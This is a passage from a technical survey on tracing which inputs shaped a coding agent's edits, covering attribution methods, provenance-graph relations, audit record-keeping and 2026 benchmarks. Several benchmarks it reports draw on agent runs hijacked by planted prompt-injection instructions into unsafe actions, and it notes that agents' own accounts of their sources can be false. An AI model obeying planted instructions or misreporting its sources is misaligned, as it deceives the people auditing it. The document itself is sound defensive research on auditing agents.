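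Without these filters, an edit that set an option to `true` or a counter to 0 could match most of the 21 inputs and bring back the dependency explosion. But configuration files tend to contain short, common values, so a rule strict enough to remove the false matches for `true` can also remove the right match for a tax rate.

AGENTS.md is harder to match because its rule that constants belong in billing.py never appears in the new line, so a search of the diff's contents misses it. A search of the whole tool request finds the file name in AGENTS.md but, like NeuroTaint's shared-text test, also finds it in every other input that mentions billing.py. ContextRender's rule would credit a directory listing that the agent read before AGENTS.md, and the unique-match rule would draw no edge because the listing also matches.

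Only the methods that ask a model could connect the rule itself to the edit. Agent-Sentry's agent might report AGENTS.md as the source of the path and rates.yaml as the source of the new line. It could not name its own note, because the only permitted sources are tool calls and the user's request. Agent-Sentry's checks would rarely catch a false report about an edit, because they look for the whole argument, and a whole block of new code seldom appears word for word in an earlier file.

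ContextWeaver's model could name the reads of rates.yaml, the test log and AGENTS.md as parents, which would use up its limit of three. If the agent had written the note in a fourth step, the model would have to leave one out. It could name the note instead of rates.yaml, but the owner would then have to follow two judgments to get back to rates.yaml, first to the note and then to the note's own parents. ContextWeaver also bars steps with failed tests from becoming parents. If the test log recorded a failure, the system would exclude it, although a failing test is often the reason for an edit.

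### Cheap to make and easy to check

Exact matching has to search 165 pairs of texts to link all ten edits to their earlier reads, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. The same log and rule always give the same edges, so the owner can build the graph months later, even if the model is no longer available. LMLineage is less stable because its search includes random steps. Before Hou and colleagues fixed the random seed, the share of sentences for which a stretch of text matched better than the whole document varied between 76% and 85%. A model that names sources may also answer differently the next time, and the agent's own reports exist only if someone set up the system to collect them during the run.

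A reviewer can check an exact match by opening rates.yaml and edit 7 and finding 0.19 in both. If the match in another file is only part of a version number, the reviewer can dismiss that edge in seconds. Checking an ablation score requires running the model again.

The reviewer confirms only that two texts correspond and that the agent read one before writing the other. Both would still be true if the model had known the rate from training and ignored the file. An exact search can also miss a file that did cause the number, for example if the file gave the rate as 19% and the agent converted it to 0.19. An embedding search might find that match, but it could also match a line about some other tax rate.

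Correspondence can still be the more useful relation for correcting a wrong value. Leave-one-out scores both rates.yaml and the test log at zero, while a text search for 0.19 links both to edit 7. If rates.yaml is wrong, the owner needs to review every edit that contains 0.19, whichever copy the model read. A search like this wouldn't help with a mistake in AGENTS.md, because the edits would share no value with it.

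## How accurate attribution is on long agent runs

To measure how often an attribution method picks the right source, a researcher needs agent runs in which someone has already marked the right sources. Three groups built sets of such runs in 2026. They define a right answer differently, so scores on one set can't be compared directly with scores on another.

### Eight runs and five annotators

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for what led an agent to an action, whether or not the action was a mistake. In one of their cases, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. Earlier in the run, the user had ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and reported that it had helped them earn $800. Their method gives that report the highest score.

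The method splits the run into components, such as a user message or a tool result, and reveals them to the model in order. After each one, it computes ψ, the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The score of component i is the change that it brings:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

Suppose again that, in the invented tax-rate run, the model writes 0.19 with probability 0.95 once it has seen either rates.yaml or the test log, and with probability 0.05 before that. The file the agent read first scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = 2.94, and the other scores 0. Leave-one-out finds neither copy, while this incremental method finds whichever one the agent happened to read first.

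Within the highest-scoring components, Qian and colleagues score single sentences. They add two quantities: the fall in log-probability when a sentence is missing, and the log-probability given that sentence alone minus the log-probability given the whole history so far. The whole-history term cancels, which leaves

score(s) = ln p(action | only s) − ln p(action | everything except s).

This helps when a file contains the same information twice. If rates.yaml were the only source of the rate but gave it on two lines, leave-one-out would score both lines 0, the same as an irrelevant line. With the same probabilities, the formula above would also score each rate line 0, but it would score an irrelevant line ln 0.05 − ln 0.95 = −2.94, so the rate lines would rank first.

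The researchers constructed eight test runs with Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each final action, and the reference answer contained only the sentences all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence was in that set 93.75% of the time for this method and 81.25% of the time for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures are multiples of 1/16, which suggests 16 scored items and a lead of two items. Requiring all five people to agree also leaves only the obvious sentences in the reference answer. The figures measure how often each method picks the right sentence within a component, not how often it picks the right component, which matters more when an agent has read 21 files.

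### One primary cause for each action

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues tests whether an attribution method picks the right component, using 1,351 runs from AgentDojo and two parts of Agent3Sigma, another agent-security benchmark. A component is a system instruction, a message, a retrieved memory, a reasoning step, or a tool call together with its result. Each run has one action to explain. The agent carried out the user's task in 409 runs, did something unsafe in 532, and refused in 410. The method ranks every earlier component and succeeds if the component marked as the primary cause comes first.

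A language model marked the components. A program then checked that each marked component existed and came before the action, and another model checked whether the label fitted the definitions. Labels that failed went back to a model for repair. Chen and colleagues mention human review in their list of contributions, but the procedure they describe doesn't include it. They accept that some runs have other plausible explanations.

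The paper tests two simple methods, leave-one-out and the incremental method from Qian and colleagues. It reports how scores change with the distance between the marked cause and the action, but not with the length of the run. The table pools the paper's results for the three kinds of behaviour and shows how often each method ranked the marked cause first.

| Position of the marked cause | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
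|---|---|---|---|
| Directly before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| Two or more components before it | 838 | 32% | 30% |
| All scored runs | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Leave-one-out's entire lead comes from runs in which the cause was directly before the action. A rule that always named the last component before the action would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs (38%), slightly more often than the incremental method.

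Most of these runs are also short. Each group averages between about 7 and 22 components per run, although the longest run has 97. Edit 7 comes after 21 reads and six earlier edits, so its history is already longer than any group's average.

Leave-one-out did worst on ordinary tasks in which the marked cause was further back in the context. It ranked that cause first in 12% of them, compared with 47% for the incremental method. This is probably because the agent's plans and earlier tool calls already reveal what the user asked for, so removing the request changes little. On refusals, leave-one-out ranked the marked cause first in 70% of cases, compared with 15% for the incremental method.

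Some unsafe runs also have labels for the chain of intermediate components. On average, the three components that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the unsafe action, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which the attacker's influence had spread. Someone tracing a bad value back to its origin needs those earlier steps.

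Chen and colleagues describe an agent that completes its task despite a planted instruction, and mark the user's original request as the primary cause. By the same reasoning, the marked cause of edit 7 would probably be the user's request to work on the billing program. A method that ranked rates.yaml first would then be wrong. The file couldn't appear in a chain either, because the benchmark has chains only for unsafe actions.

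### Asking about one aspect of an action

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, argue that the source of an action depends on what someone wants explained. In their example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. The decision comes from a clause in the airline's policy, and the reservation number comes from a user's message. Each item in their benchmark, A³Bench, therefore includes a question along with the run and the action. For edit 7, asking which policy led the agent to billing.py should return AGENTS.md, and asking where 0.19 came from should return a file that contains the rate.

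A³Bench has 1,396 questions about runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation. GPT-4.1 was the agent in 1,141 of them and Qwen3.5-9B in the rest. A typical action has 23 steps before it, and its source is five steps back. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Each answer names one source, the point where the relevant information or rule first took effect, and the intermediate steps that carried it to the action.

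Their own method doesn't need access to the model that acted. It gives the run to a small open model and asks which of two actions should come next, the real one or an alternative that lacks the part being traced, such as updating an address "without committing to" a particular ZIP code. It then computes how sensitive the small model's preference is to each earlier token, giving more weight to tokens whose embeddings resemble those of the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Three small models each rank the steps this way. If all three put the same step first, the method returns that step. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their top candidates.

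The table shows how often this system named the marked source on 1,041 questions not used for tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of six directly prompted models, read the question and the whole run.

| Question | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was behind the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this parameter come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
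| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The system took 7.4 seconds per question on one GPU, and Sonnet took 14.1 seconds over the internet. The system's overall lead in accuracy is not robust. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible. Without the flagged questions, the lead shrinks, with the system at 70.4% and Sonnet at 67.9%. If the four kinds of question are also weighted equally, Sonnet leads with 66.4% against 65.0%.

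The weak result on parameters matters most for tracing a wrong tax rate. In 73% of the errors on parameter questions, the system named a later step that reused the value. For example, one customer's ZIP code first appeared in an old order that the agent had looked up, but the system credited a later call that copied it. The same error in edit 7 would mean naming the agent's own note instead of the file the note was based on. Accuracy on parameter questions rose to 51.5% when the fourth model always made the choice, using the top five candidates from each small model.

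Liu and colleagues also ran the older methods on each of the three small models. ContextCite was right 37% to 42% of the time, leave-one-out 32% to 45%, and the incremental method 0.1% to 26%. These methods took 6 to 16 seconds per question, while a single small model using the new method took 2 to 3 seconds and was right 38% to 57% of the time. But the older methods did not receive the question, so each returns the same ranking whether someone asks about the policy or the parameter, and can't put the right source first for both.

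To test whether their method responds to the question, the researchers took 40 runs, kept the action fixed and asked about a different aspect of it. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right source always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. The correct source for the original question scored 0.67 under that question and 0.36 under the new one. Under the new question, the correct source for that question scored 0.70.

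### What the reference answers record

The reference answers in all three sets come from a person or a model reading a finished run. Nobody removed the marked source and ran the agent again to see whether the action changed. Liu and colleagues state that their answers describe the visible history and don't establish what happened inside the model.

One of their results fits this distinction. They compared how often several models reproduced the recorded actions in Qwen3.5-9B's runs with how well each model found the marked sources. Some models ranked the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they reproduced its actions less often. If the labels recorded what Qwen3.5-9B had relied on, its own internals should have given it an advantage, although gradients may be too noisy for that advantage to show.

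Experts also disagree about what caused a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they marked which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure and at which step. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the part and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

An interventional reference answer comes from changing something and measuring the result. *TRACER* (2026) trains a system that decides how much of each tool's output an agent should keep. To check the system's estimates of how shortening an output affects later cost, the researchers replayed the agent from saved points with the output shortened and with it in full, using three pairs of matching random seeds. The estimated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the estimates identified 82% of the tools that ranked among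 the three most important. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis of a failed run by replaying the run with the suggested action in place of the original. It notes that an effective change doesn't have to be at the earliest cause of the failure.

These two sorts of reference answer can disagree about edit 7 and both be correct. Someone reading the log to find where 0.19 came from would probably name rates.yaml, because that file exists to hold the project's tax rate and the test log only reports it. Under the rule in A³Bench, the answer would be whichever of the two the agent read first. Ablating one file at a time would identify neither, because the model could still get the rate from the other file.

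A reader and the ablation can disagree more mildly about the rule in AGENTS.md. Suppose, as before, that the model puts the constant in billing.py 95% of the time with the rule in its context and 60% of the time without it. A reader would name AGENTS.md, without qualification, as the policy behind the location. The ablation would give it a score of only 0.46 (ln 0.95 − ln 0.60), because the model would often have chosen that file anyway.

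Leave-one-out finds the marked cause in 30% of the more distant cases. In some of the other 70%, it may still correctly identify what changed the model's output, because the annotators used a different criterion to mark causes. The benchmark can't show how often this happens.

### What a test on file edits would need

None of the three sets has separate results for file edits. Chen and colleagues list code development and file management among their environments but don't score them separately. A³Bench covers customer service and the AgentDojo tasks. The cases Qian and colleagues discuss in detail involve spending advice, a parcel delivery, an email and a memo.

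*ContextBench* (2026) is closer to the billing example. It records every piece of code that a coding agent opens while fixing an issue and compares the list with code that people have verified as relevant. This measures whether the agent found the right code, but not whether that code shaped its edit. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, analyses 29,260 runs by coding agents and automatically measures how much of the code they keep came from what they learned by running something. In one run, an agent creates a Telegram channel, reads the response and writes a parser to fit it. The response appears to be the parser's source, but an automatic link between the two would need checking against a reference answer.

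A researcher could produce reference answers by planting known information in the agent's inputs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar method in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of agent failures with 12,326 labels. Each label comes from replaying a run up to some point and injecting one error, so the researchers know where the failure began. For edits, the researcher could put an unusual tax rate, such as 0.1837, into one file of a test repository, and a different one, such as 0.2216, into the same file in a second copy. The model couldn't supply such unusual rates from its training. The agent would then do the same task many times in each copy. If a constant or a calculated price in an edit consistently differed between the copies, that edit depended on the file.

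Planting an instruction needs more care because it may have no effect. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Codex and Claude on real repositories with and without their AGENTS.md files. On the two tasks chosen for a closer check, the file never turned a failure into a pass. On one of them, Claude passed two of three attempts without the file and one of three with the file always present. Pass rates can't show whether a file influenced an edit, since an agent can follow a rule about where constants belong and still fail the tests. The planted rule should ask for something the agent would rarely do unprompted, such as putting constants in an oddly named file, and the researcher should check where the constants went before scoring any method. If a rule raised the share of runs that used the intended file from 60% to 95%, a little over 20 runs with the rule and as many without it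 would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some versions of the test should put the same rate in a test log, so that removing either file alone doesn't change the edit. A method should then get full credit only for reporting both files. Other versions should include files on the same topic that don't affect the edit, the case that NeuroTaint always got wrong in TaintBench. To measure the effect of length, the researcher could vary the number of unrelated reads between the planted file and the task, say 5, 20 and 80, while keeping both the same. The comparison by Chen and colleagues can't isolate this effect, because runs with a distant cause also differ in other ways.

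For each edit, the score should count how many recorded edges are right and how many planted influences the method found. Checking only the top-ranked source is too lenient when an edit has several sources. For edit 7, a method could correctly rank AGENTS.md first, and the owner would still not know that the wrong rate came from rates.yaml.

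## What a recorded derivation edge should contain

Suppose an attribution method has linked edit 7 in the invented tax-rate run to rates.yaml, the test log and AGENTS.md. If the provenance graph stores only those three names, a reviewer months later can't tell whether a program logged each link, a model inferred it or the agent claimed it. The reviewer also can't tell that two of the files contained the number and the third determined only where it went.

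### Nine relations and four origins

W3C's provenance vocabulary can record that an edit used a file, but not that the file supports what the edit asserts. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues keep W3C's relations for use, generation and derivation, strengthen four of its weaker relations, and add two, Support and Contradict. They group the nine relations by the kind of test that establishes each one.

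| Relation | Claim | How someone establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | A step received an item, or produced one | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Compare the contents, or take the agent's word |
| Depend-on | Without the item, the step would have had other arguments | Ablate or replay |
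| Trigger | Without the item, the step would not have happened | Ablate or replay, unless the software starts the step automatically |
| Support | The evidence justifies a claim or a step | Read both |
| Contradict | Two items can't both be true | Read both |
| Invalidate | Later evidence makes an item unusable | Read both, and compare their dates and authority |

These relations distinguish two kinds of control influence. AGENTS.md determined only which file the agent edited, so edit 7 has a Depend-on edge to it. If AGENTS.md had caused the agent to make an edit at all, the relation would be Trigger.

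It's less clear whether edit 7 depends on rates.yaml. Under the survey's condition, a step depends on an item if the step would have gone differently had the item been "absent or different". For this file the two cases may give opposite answers, because the test log makes up for a missing rates.yaml but would conflict with a corrected one. An edge labelled Depend-on therefore also has to record whether the dependence was tested by removing the item or by changing it.

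Unlike W3C, Wang and colleagues treat Derive as transitive, although they say its meaning is unchanged. Under their version, the agent's note would be enough to link edit 7 to rates.yaml. Depend-on isn't transitive in general, so a search that follows a chain of Depend-on edges finds only possible dependencies.

Every edge also has an origin. Instrumented edges come from the software that runs the agent, inferred edges from a model or person who judged them afterwards, and declared edges from the agent's own report. A program computes derived edges from the rest of the graph. Use edges are always instrumented, but Depend-on edges are always inferred, because no log can show what would have happened without the input. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should report a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes origins. If the agent notes that the rate came from rates.yaml, that is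 a declared edge, and a later text match would add an inferred one. Keeping both would let a reviewer see where the agent's account and the evidence disagree.

The graph should also keep edges from sources that turn out to be wrong. When someone discovers the error in rates.yaml, the survey's scheme would add a Contradict edge from the new evidence to the file and an Invalidate edge to the agent's note. The old edges stay, because they explain why billing.py contained 0.19. A dispute may also depend on whether somebody changed the record afterwards, and none of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to protect against that.

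### Saving enough to repeat the test

A reviewer who doubts an inferred edge may want to repeat the test that produced it. Mahale derives twelve record-keeping requirements from what is needed to calculate a step's direct and mediated effects separately, and groups them into levels. At the first level above ordinary filed documentation, someone can recover which steps led to a result and in what order, which most monitoring tools already allow. At the next, someone can rerun a chosen step while the other steps keep their original randomness. The highest level is for contested decisions and requires, for example, that the parties name who holds each part of the record.

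The randomness requirement is the easiest to overlook. An ordinary random-number generator produces numbers in sequence, so if a replayed step writes a longer note than the original did, every later step gets different numbers. Mahale's specification instead computes each number from the run's identifier, the step's position and the number of the replay, so step 11 gets the same numbers however much text step 10 produced. An extra step would still shift the positions, so the method works best when the replay has the same steps in the same order as the original run. The requirement is easy to meet when designing the system, but it can't be met after a run has finished.

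The most expensive requirement is saving the model's probabilities at every random choice, and Mahale expects that providers would try to negotiate it away. A replay that skips a tool because rerunning it would be unsafe must also record the omission. Mahale says the specification is untested and its cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement.

Mahale wrote it with the European Union's AI Act in mind. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a credit refusal, ask the organisation that used the AI system for an explanation. According to Mahale, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties to keep logs and technical documentation for those systems to 2 December 2027. For about sixteen months, people can therefore ask for an explanation, but the Act doesn't require anyone to have kept the records behind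 it. Even after that, according to Mahale, the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it requires logs to be kept for at least six months, compared with ten years for the documentation. Mahale accepts that Article 86 doesn't require anyone to trace a decision to one component. These duties probably don't cover an agent that edits a billing program, but they could cover one that helps decide on loans.

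### From a score to an edge

ContextCite gives a file a weight of 2.94 and GIF gives a span 82 bits, but neither measure has a natural cut-off above which the link is real. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off from labelled examples and state how often it will miss a real link. They study ordinary programs that call a language model by filling a prompt template with values, such as a user's question or a document. They count a value as linked to the output if the output visibly reflects the value's content or contains a decision that the value determined.

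Sightline runs a model once over the recorded prompt and output, and measures how much each attention head draws on each value while producing the output. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per value. A logistic regression trained on labelled calls combines them into one score. In one example, the question that decided the output scored 5.7, and a separator that the model had attended to without using scored −6.7.

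To set the cut-off, Xu and colleagues take labelled calls from many repository families, each being a repository with its copies. They draw one real link at random from each family, since links from the same family tend to be missed together, and sort the scores. For n families and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down.

With 999 families and a tolerance of 1%, k is 10. If a new case resembles the calibration cases, its real link is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the cut-off is at most 10 in 1,000. With fewer than 99 families, k is 0 and the system must keep every link.

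This calibration works for any score, because a poor score gets a cut-off so low that few false links fall below it. Xu and colleagues ran Sightline and seven other methods, which they implemented themselves, on 2,842 calls from 2,103 repository families, using four small open models. The table shows the share of false links that each method dropped at a 1% tolerance, as a range over the four models.

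| Score | Calibrated on the same collection | Calibrated on an older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% | 43.8–60.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 13.2–18.9% | 0.3–16.8% |
| ContextCite | 14.6–18.8% | 0.5–6.9% |
| AT2 | 1.1–37.7% | 7.2–38.4% |
| GIF over 32 output tokens | 0.6–12.1% | 3.1–22.1% |

Sightline missed about 1% of real links, as intended. That rate is an average over many calls, so it doesn't mean a particular edge has a 99% chance of being right, and the calibration doesn't limit false edges. The miss rate also depends on labels from three large models that read each prompt and output. The programs' real inputs weren't available, so a language model filled the blanks in the prompts with plausible made-up values. To check Sightline without labels, Xu and colleagues planted unique values in prompts, and Sightline reported all 476 that the models copied into their outputs.

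Only 12% to 14% of the links in this data were false, whereas 18 of the 21 reads before edit 7 had no influence on it. If Sightline's pruning rates held there, about 6 to 10 of the 18 would remain alongside the three real ones, and the owner of the billing program would get a list of 9 to 13 files. The test closest to an agent's edit used 120 tool calls by a Qwen3-8B agent on AgentDojo, none of them file edits. With a 5% tolerance, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the next best method, and missed 3.9% of the real links.

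Coding agents often copy a value with near certainty, and scores tend to fail in those cases. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline to miss 5% of links overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident. Setting a separate cut-off for each fifth solved this at the 1% tolerance and reduced pruning only slightly. With extra copies of a value in the prompt, Sightline still ranked the original above an unrelated text almost perfectly, so it would probably keep both rates.yaml and the test log. But its labels count any value that the output reflects, so the edges wouldn't show which file the model copied the number from.

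### What coding tools record today

Git can show which commit last changed a line. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the conversation behind the line. The tool, a VS Code extension, takes a hidden snapshot after each agent edit, and a developer can click a line to read the prompts and replies that produced it. The final prompt is often something like "go with the first option", so for Claude Code and Codex the tool also includes up to five earlier prompts that led to no edits. Of the other tools that Albu and colleagues compare, Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line to a whole session, and PromptTrace links it to a single prompt.

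For edit 7, Tracybot would return the user's request and the agent's replies, where rates.yaml appears only if the agent mentioned it. Tracybot's evaluation was a focus group of seven people and a survey in which 24 people judged screenshots. It didn't test whether the traces help anyone find an error.

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording an input. Its agent writes a program, has a model write tests for it, and repairs the failures one at a time. Whenever a repair changes a snippet, the system stores a database row with the failing test, the round, the failure text and the model's explanation. In the survey's terms, the link to the failure is an instrumented Trigger edge, because the software starts each repair in response to a failure, and the explanation is a declared edge. In a test on 30 small programming tasks, about 30% of snippets had such a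 row. The design relies on giving the model one failure at a time, and there is no such single cause to log when a coding agent has read 21 files before an edit.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, trace code to the steps that wrote it. They replayed, in order, the edits from 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, and credited each block of changed lines in the final code to the last step that had touched it. They then reverted each block by itself and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues, the replay reproduced the final code exactly in 96.7% of runs, and on average 11% of an agent's code blocks were unnecessary for the tests. The replay is a dependable way to establish that edit 7 wrote the tax rate, but if edit 9 had only reformatted that line, edit 9 would get the credit. Reverting a block shows whether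 the tests need it, but not why the agent wrote it. If the project's tests expect 0.19, the block with the wrong rate would count as needed.

None of these three tools links an edit to the files the agent read, but they could be combined with methods that do. A replay would connect the faulty line to edit 7, the log would connect edit 7 to its 21 reads, and an attribution method would rank those reads.

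### Recording what a conclusion rests on

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* offers evidence that dependency edges are worth storing. It simulates an assistant that must verify software and other objects before publishing them. Verification requires costly tool calls, so the assistant remembers earlier results to avoid repeating checks. In one history, a library passes because the model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, and six sessions after that asks to publish the library. The stored result, "passed", was correct when the assistant saved it, but the key it depended on is no longer valid.

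The paper's system, Tether, adds one field to each stored result, listing the exact versions that the result depends on. Before the assistant sees a result, a program follows these edges through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the program changes the result from passed to unsettled. The assistant then checks the object again.

When the messages stated the relations next to the results, the assistant published 0.3% of the objects that had a failure upstream, compared with 62% when it used the same kind of memory without edges. It also made 37% fewer verification calls than an assistant that checked everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the relations and the results appeared in different sessions, the rate of unsafe publication rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% because the system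 missed more edges.

These relations appeared in the text as plain statements, such as that a library uses a model. A model that turned them into edges recovered 99.8% of them in the easier setting. Finding which of 21 files influenced an edit is much harder, so the experiment shows the benefit of correct edges but not how easily an agent system could obtain them. Two details also apply well to agent edits. An edge should name the exact version of rates.yaml, because otherwise it would still point to the file after someone corrected it. When a source fails, a program should mark the edits that depend on it as unsettled instead of wrong, because a later check may show they are fine.

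### The record for edit 7

An entry for edit 7 might look like this. Its scores follow from the invented probabilities in the tax-rate example, and its model version, A3, is also invented.

| Source | Kind | Method | Score | Model version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 reads | Used | Run log | None | A3 | Observed |
| rates.yaml | Content: the number 0.19 | Random ablation | 2.94 | A3 | Inferred; confirmed by removing it together with the test log |
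| Test log | Content: the number 0.19 | Random ablation | 2.94 | A3 | Inferred; confirmed by removing it together with rates.yaml |
| AGENTS.md | Control: the path billing.py | Leave-one-out | 0.46 | A3 | Inferred; not yet confirmed |

The record must store the method with each score because the methods use different scales. The 2.94 is a weight on the logit scale, and the 0.46 is a fall in log-probability. A single cut-off for both columns, such as 0.5, would keep the two sources of the number but drop the reason for its location. Each method needs its own cut-off, and the record should store it with its miss rate on labelled cases. If a small proxy model had computed the scores for a hosted one, the record would have to name both.

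The scores are also valid only if the owner blanked out the agent's note in every ablation, since the note would otherwise hide the files' influence. The record should therefore include the test settings and a pointer to the saved run.

When rates.yaml turns out to be wrong, the owner can search forward from it along all the "used" edges or only the attributed ones. The table shows which edits each search would flag, assuming only edit 7 took anything from rates.yaml.

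| Edges followed | File read just before edit 7 | File read before edit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All "used" edges | Edits 7 to 10 | Edits 1 to 10 |
| Attributed edges, if every one is right | Edit 7 | Edit 7 |
| Attributed edges, at Sightline's pruning rates | Edit 7 and 1 or 2 others | Edit 7 and 3 to 5 others |

The last row is a rough estimate, because nobody has measured those rates on file edits. By that estimate, attribution might halve the owner's work in this run without reducing it to the one edit that matters.

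With leave-one-out scores alone, the attributed search from rates.yaml would have returned nothing, but the "used" edges would still have led to edit 7. The owner could review the attributed edits first and then the rest, while a program that reverses edits automatically could act only on the confirmed edges. The "used" edges take little storage, 165 for the whole run, and keeping them lets the owner score the same candidates again when a better method appears. A graph containing only the attributed edges would leave out every file that the first method missed.
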